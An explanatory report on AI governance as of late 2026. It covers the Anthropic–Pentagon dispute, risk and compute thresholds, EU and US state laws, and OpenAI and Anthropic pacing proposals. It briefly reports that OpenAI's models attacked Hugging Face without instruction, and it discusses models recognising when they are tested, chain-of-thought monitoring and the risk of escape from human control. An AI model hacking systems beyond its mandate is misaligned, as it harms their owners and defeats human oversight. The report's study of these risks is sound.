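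Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

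Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier could veto its operations. His spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Under Secretary Emil Michael objected to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time, which he took as a demand to approve operations. He also feared the company might alter or disable the model during a war.

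If the department wanted neither use, accepting the two limits would seem to have made little difference to it. The parties were arguing about who sets the limits. The restrictions imposed by a promise to obey the law change whenever the law does, while a contractual limit stays until both sides agree to change it. The government also has a large part in writing and interpreting the law. But a contractual limit lets an unelected company restrict a democratic government, and an officer might have to guess during an operation what the company means by "mass surveillance".

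On 27 February 2026, after Amodei had publicly refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Yet the department kept negotiating with Anthropic, and on 4 March Michael wrote that they were "very close". Other agencies soon began using Mythos Preview.

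Two courts have reached different results, largely because the laws define the risk differently:

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic: the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism, without due process | For the department, by 2 to 1: training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive |
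| Effect | Set aside that designation and the wider bans | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product. The California court found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each new model before use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates. The department has good reason to worry about hidden refusals in a military system, but by the appeals court's reasoning, almost any supplier that trains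 its model to refuse something could be a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on television the same day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management,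 a much broader ban than the two exclusions in the court record.

### What a limit on use can reach

A capability threshold would not cover most of the practices on the EU's list. Matching faces or digitally undressing someone in a photograph takes only a small program, which could not build a weapon or attack a network. Improving such a program can increase the harm, since a more accurate face recogniser leads to fewer wrongful stops but also makes everyone else easier to track. A limit on use can forbid this tracking while still allowing face recognition at passport gates. A court can also enforce such a limit with ordinary evidence of what somebody did, without predicting what a model might make possible.

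General-purpose models are harder to cover because they have no single purpose, which is one reason the EU gives their developers separate duties. A market researcher and a secret police force might send the same request to summarise 500 people's social media posts. A company that hosts its model can look for patterns across many requests, but it cannot do this for a model whose weights it has published. Anthropic cannot see the Department of Defense's requests at all, so the two exclusions in its contract were promises it had no technical means of enforcing. Training the model to refuse would be more effective, but the appeals court counted that as manipulation.

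A ban on uses also assumes that a person chooses the use. Nobody at OpenAI asked its models to break into Hugging Face, so a rule against using AI for hacking would not have prevented it. The company needed limits on what the models could do and access during the test.

States are the hardest users to restrict because they write the laws and can exempt their own armed forces, as the EU did. This is why some campaigners want international red lines. A supplier can refuse to sell to a state, but the state can usually buy elsewhere. In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all his department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

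## Limits set by amount of risk or computing power

A ban on certain uses does not specify how much risk is acceptable in a lawful system. In aviation, nuclear power and several other industries, regulators set a numerical limit on risk before anyone estimates the risk of a particular plane or reactor. AI law mostly relies instead on the amount of computation used to train a model, because developers can calculate it and nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

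### Acceptable risk in other industries

If one type of aircraft flies 10 million hours a year, a failure that occurs at the aviation limit of once in a billion flight-hours will happen about once a century. The limit applies to each possible failure separately, so the risk for the whole aircraft can be many times higher.

Nuclear regulators assess the risk of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance per reactor-year, or about once a century across 100 reactors. Core damage does not always release radiation outside the plant, so regulators set separate limits for harm to people. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US limit for individual risk applies to people living within a mile of the plant, and the limit for societal risk covers everyone within 50 miles.

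The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from one person's risk of dying in a given year:

| Annual risk of death for one person | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable for everyone |

Between the upper and lower levels, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It can refuse a further safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would cut the annual risk of death for each of the 1,000 people living near a chemical plant from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. That would save one life every 25 years on average. The plant would have to install the valve if it cost £100,000, but not if it cost £1 billion. Critics find the rule vague and say it holds back innovation.

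Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, though some looked at the risks people accept when they drive, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Koessler and colleagues found that limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from a probability of one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. A numerical limit is therefore still a judgement, but it is public, and a company cannot adjust it after seeing its own results.

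### An expected-harm calculation for AI

To apply the same method to AI, a developer has to estimate how much harm a model would add. For attacks that people carry out with the model's help, the expected number of deaths per year is:

capable malicious actors × probability that each tries × probability of success × deaths per successful attack

The developer estimates the expected harm with the model and without it, then subtracts the second figure from the first. In an invented example, 2,000 malicious actors are capable of an attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting one in a given year, so two attempts are expected each year. A successful attack kills 1,000 people. Attempts succeed 0.2% of the time without the model and 0.5% of the time with it. Expected deaths are 4 a year without the model and 10 with it, so the model adds 6. This is below the developer's limit of 10 added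 deaths a year, so the developer can release the model.

Nobody knows how likely such people are to try, however, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Chance that each actor tries | Attempts a year | Deaths without the model | Deaths with it | Added deaths | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | Release |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | Release |
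| 1 in 100 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 60 | Do not release without more safeguards |

The model is equally capable in all three rows. In the last row, safeguards would have to remove five sixths of the added harm before the developer could release the model. Testing the model can improve the estimate of how often attempts succeed, but it provides little information about how many people will try. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence about attackers, so neither can do the whole calculation well. The model might also lead more people to try, in which case the two calculations need different numbers of attempts.

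It would take a long time to correct the estimate from experience. Six added deaths a year means, on average, one additional attack every 167 years, so several decades without one would not show that the estimate was too high.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to state how much risk they accept, partly because expected deaths or economic damage can be compared across different dangers. Without such a measure, a company may unknowingly set stricter capability thresholds for hacking than for biology. A risk limit also lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may keep poor ones in use. Companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause a catastrophe without asking how likely that is, which can make their thresholds stricter than necessary.

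They argue against letting the estimates decide, mainly because there have been few AI incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well how the models work or why they fail. They also note that a general-purpose model has more consequences than anyone can foresee, so a regulator must first specify which harms count. They therefore recommend using the acceptable level of risk mainly to choose capability thresholds.

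In the invented example, if there are two attempts a year, the limit of 10 added deaths allows the model to raise the success rate from 0.2% to 0.7%. The capability threshold is then the level of help that would raise it that far. If there are 20 attempts a year, the model could raise the rate only to 0.25%. The tenfold uncertainty therefore affects the capability threshold as much as it affected the release decision, but experts can debate it before a company has a finished model waiting for release. After that, the developer only has to test how much help the model gives, which is hard but more manageable.

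Risk estimates can also directly influence a decision without determining it. For example, a company whose estimate is above the limit might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Any such limit needs rules about what to count. If a developer divides the danger into ten kinds of attack and allows 10 added deaths for each, it has allowed 100 in total. A limit on harm within 12 months suits business planning but misses a weapon that takes three years to build. The rules must also set the baseline against which marginal risk is measured, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent ones.

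### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Some AI companies have put numbers on the severity of harm but not on its probability. xAI's framework focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the framework 0% on having a fully quantitative risk tolerance, since "non-trivial" could mean a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

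Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, take a broader approach. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, covers discrimination, manipulation and economic disruption as well as weapons and hacking. The first draft dealt only with malicious use, but workshop participants argued that the most likely harms would build up gradually as AI spread through important services. Including these harms avoids ignoring dangers merely because they are hard to count, but it also makes a single numerical limit harder to set, since there is no obvious way to weigh deaths against what the paper calls "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

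Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. In the invented example, a developer that thinks its estimate could be ten times too low might set its limit at one added death a year instead of 10, and would then hold back the model estimated to add six. The margin protects against underestimating the number of attackers, but it also blocks more models that would have been safe enough.

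In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and tried to estimate the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the damage they do. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts.

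The results suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine kinds of attack, most of all from phishing. The estimated damage fell for the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the imaginary experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and partly to how these experts stated their uncertainty. The human experts predicted much larger increases than the imaginary ones for ransomware against smaller companies, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

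Consulting more human experts might not settle the disagreement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants worried that few people understand both AI and the danger being studied. Many of them therefore wanted to find out whether AI models could replace human experts in such studies, although they knew the method was unproven.

A decision about risk can stay the same even when a figure behind it is uncertain by a factor of ten. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year if anyone could use it. This assumes that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $100 billion, the model would add about $14 billion, far above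 the paper's $1 billion reference level. If only vetted customers could use the model, whether the added damage exceeded $1 billion would depend on the starting figure.

The $68 billion is still a rough estimate. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including how much each form of access changes the harm, and they did not subtract any benefit to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defenders' own AI tools are most mature. Without those crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The comparison with the $1 billion reference is also loose, because that figure comes from laws about single incidents, while the estimate adds up many small crimes over a year.

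For these reasons, they propose a safety trigger based on a test of what a model can do, not on the dollar estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack within a fixed computation budget and number of attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, so both would have met the trigger. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, where the risk estimate explains why an ability matters and a test of that ability triggers the safeguards.

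For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. AI models mostly help with the stages that depend on information, and most existing tests cover those. The later stages, such as stabilizing and spreading an agent, depend more on practical skill and equipment, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with them.

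### Computing power as a first filter

For many language models, developers can estimate training computation with a formula from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 8 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10^24, slightly less than the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so two developers could honestly put the same model on different sides of the threshold.

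Developers must also count later training and the computation they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. They do not have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model used to teach a smaller one. Some of the smaller model's ability may therefore come from computation that does not count towards the threshold.

Better algorithms also make training compute a less reliable measure. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying well below the threshold. Perplexity, which Pachocki has proposed as a measure, would at least reflect such improvements.

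The fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Experts and EU governments urged the Commission to update the threshold, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

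A further problem is that a developer can improve a finished model's performance without more training, by letting it think for longer or by having it try many answers and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times as much computation at run time. Providing that much computation to every customer would be expensive, but an attacker may need only one good answer. The essay suggests a lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of computation at run time. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing regime attaches any duty to run-time computation.

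These weaknesses would be serious if the threshold decided which models a company may build, as it would under some proposed treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with absolute ceilings between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. In the EU, the threshold only decides which developers have extra duties. The Commission can extend those duties to a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that they should not apply to a model above it. But regulators mostly depend on developers to report how much computing power they used, since no country has an independent technical way to check.

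### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

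The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the law's closest equivalent to a risk threshold. It names four dangers that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must explain which levels are acceptable and leave a safety margin. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

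The code does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can comply while accepting very different levels. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to challenge their judgement. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce the risks, and have the model recalled from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

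California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in a federal order that President Trump revoked in 2025. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and publish a report when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

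Like xAI's framework, this definition gives a number for the harm but none for its probability. It determines which dangers a developer must write about but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but Anterola and colleagues note that it cannot penalise a developer for failing to meet an industry-wide safety standard.

New York came closer to setting such a standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, brought most of the text into line with California's law, and cut the maximum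 fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The deleted clause did not define "unreasonable" either, so a developer could not have known exactly what was illegal. But a court could have decided what was unreasonable by looking at the tests, the safeguards and what other developers did, as courts do in negligence cases against manufacturers. Under the final version, a developer that openly describes a dangerous model and follows its own weak framework may not violate the act.

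Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds outside audits. Unlike a published framework alone, these can reveal that a developer is not doing what it claims. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) still groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as transparency legislation, and argues that governments now need the power to block a release.

| Law | What developers must do | Can the authorities stop a model? |
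|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Yes, the Commission can have it recalled from the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report on models and incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | No, since the amendments |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose safety practices and undergo audits | No, it relies on disclosure and audits |

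The Commission has the least power over models before their release and after their weights are published. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a recall can stop official distribution but cannot retrieve existing copies. California covers part of the pre-release gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, though it cannot order them to stop that use.

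## The 2026 proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of development

Laws based on computing power or catastrophic risk apply to each model separately and do not limit how soon a developer can use a finished model to help build a better one. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed ways to slow the use of models to build their successors. OpenAI wants developers to stop at an agreed level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic wants a law that makes developers wait before a new model helps to build its successor, and it has begun a shorter version of that wait itself.

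### From the staff letter to the November statements

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the means to slow automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. He conceded that the attack did little economic damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars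 in damage. This is his own forecast, and he gives no calculation for it in the essay's opening argument.

He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*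 reports that he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards at once, because legislation is slow.

In early November, METR's review of Anthropic supported his first reason. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. However, tasks with clear instructions are only part of AI research, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from judging how reliable the estimate is. The estimate also doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research, which uses a different comparison.

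On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed common limits on development. Two days later, Axios reported that staff had fears about unreleased models. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

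### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers score the model on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token)

perplexity = exp(L)

N is the number of tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. L is the mean loss, or log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI publishes. Both L and the perplexity fall as predictions improve. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the logarithms add up to about −2.30. L is then 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15, the same as if the model always had to choose between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

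The first and last columns below summarise figures in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
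| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects something important to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what it will be and may not have a test for it. Developers could therefore use perplexity to tell when a model is likely to have new abilities, but not whether those abilities will be dangerous.

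Pachocki is in a hurry because AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks pretraining research could produce a similar burst of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. AI will also help with monitoring, but he doubts monitoring will keep up.

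One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while AI researchers have to use computation to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. OpenAI attributes its fast progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation.

### The rule OpenAI proposes

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, and would then agree on the next limit and milestone. Perplexity falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer could see a model approaching the limit and stop in time, whereas a capability test might reveal an ability only after the model has it.

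Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that someone is testing or training them.

In their statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman also propose limiting how much more capable than people AI becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned. They argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their second principle, which is close to Pachocki's rule, is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they want the test to focus on monitorability.

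Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity doesn't measure how capable an AI is relative to people, which is what their first principle would limit. Someone would have to decide what score corresponds to an AI that people can no longer understand, and they couldn't work this out from the table of past scores.

### Can perplexity support a common limit?

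The most immediate problem with a common limit on loss per token is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one laboratory divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. With a limit of 0.70, the second laboratory would have to stop while the first could continue.

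Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) pointed out that such limits would favour OpenAI, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that correcting for the difference was easy. Davidmanheim still thought that a company acting in good faith would not have left others to explain why the rule needed correcting.

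Loss per byte would solve this problem. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, so its size does not depend on how a laboratory forms its tokens. If the text in the example is 5,000 bytes long, both models score 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.20. But the laboratories would still have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival can't repeat the measurement without that code, and if OpenAI published it, developers could train on it. A neutral tester could keep a secret collection of texts and run every company's models on it. The collection would need to be varied, because a model trained mostly on software would have an advantage on code over one trained mostly on books.

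Perplexity also fails to capture much of the capability a model gains after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki himself notes in Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, although almost three years separated them. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have barely restricted that progress.

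The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data. The graph also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but it would matter if he were, because the recent fall in perplexity is part of the case for acting quickly.

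Even with perfect measurements, the same improvement in loss could represent different amounts of progress at different scores. No model can reach a loss of zero, since some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 removes about 38% of its avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but 75% if it is 0.68. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so limits at equal intervals of loss would allow increasingly large steps in capability.

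Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects developers to get around the measure, for example by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without losing any ability they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy on a known dataset, but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman also objects that even honest developers could keep discovering better training methods while they wait at the limit, which would allow rapid progress once the limit is lifted or a rival steals the methods. He would rather cap the computing power available to developers.

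Perplexity still has an advantage over training-compute thresholds because it reflects improvements in methods, and Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for limits on pace. Mowshowitz wants all frontier developers to publish their scores, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same family. Publication would be useful even if the companies never agree on a limit, since a sudden fall in one company's scores would be a warning.

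Perplexity needs to be combined with other tests to work as a limit, and Pachocki did propose "other measurements". But he set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Constantin finds that Altman and Brockman's statement doesn't set them either, and that it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. The milestone is equally undefined. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that continuing is safe. If he is right, developers will either wait indefinitely or continue on weak evidence, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

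### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers an "early outline" of legislation based on five principles. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the main requirements:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies must assess the risks from a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security before they train it or use it internally.
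2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test models. Regulators can block a commercial release, and also internal training or use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders with employee-like access assess each company's safety practices.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A significantly more capable model may not contribute to research on better models for its first 60 to 90 days.
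5. *Pacing the frontier.* Developers may not train or deploy models that cross specified capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others kept theirs. He also wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits just because it complied with the legislation.

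On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two can be enforced as they stand. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law but reveals little. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. The value of the assessments therefore depends largely on who audits them and whether the auditor can reject one. The power to block training would help enforce the auditor's findings, but a regulator would need a standard for "unacceptable" risk, which no current AI law provides.

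### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to keep AI research from accelerating out of control and to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

A 90-day wait delays the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers can continue with the older model in the meantime. In a hypothetical example, a developer needs 120 days to build its next model using the old one. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the same work takes 60 days. With a 90-day wait, the developer does 90 days' worth of work with the old model, then finishes the remaining 30 days' worth in 15. The total is 105 days instead of 60, so the wait delays the next model by 45 days.

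| Wait before using the new model | Days to the next model if the new one doubles research speed | Days if it makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| 14 days | 67 | 25 |
| 60 days | 90 | 66 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

A waiting period therefore matters most when AI does most of the research. If models only double the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the next model by a week. If they make research ten times as fast, the same wait doubles the time between models to 25 days, which still leaves people little time to understand each one. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take about three months even at the faster speed.

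Developers might avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, so that none is "significantly" more capable than the one before. The law would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a full wait. Otherwise, small steps could add up, as they do when developers judge open models by marginal risk.

The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. In Anthropic's trial, staff may use a new model for security, alignment and safety research as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. This is sensible, because those fields need to catch up. But a tool that finds errors in training data may improve both a model's alignment and its abilities, and Anthropic itself decides whether building one counts as safety work. Outside evaluators could check some of these decisions if they can see what staff ask the model to do.

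Amodei calls the trial an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Anthropic's 14 days are far shorter than the 90 he recommends for everyone. Amodei wants a law because a company that waits 90 days could fall behind rivals that don't wait. The shorter trial at least lets Anthropic find out whether its staff can follow such a rule.

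### Anthropic's training delay and paused releases

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

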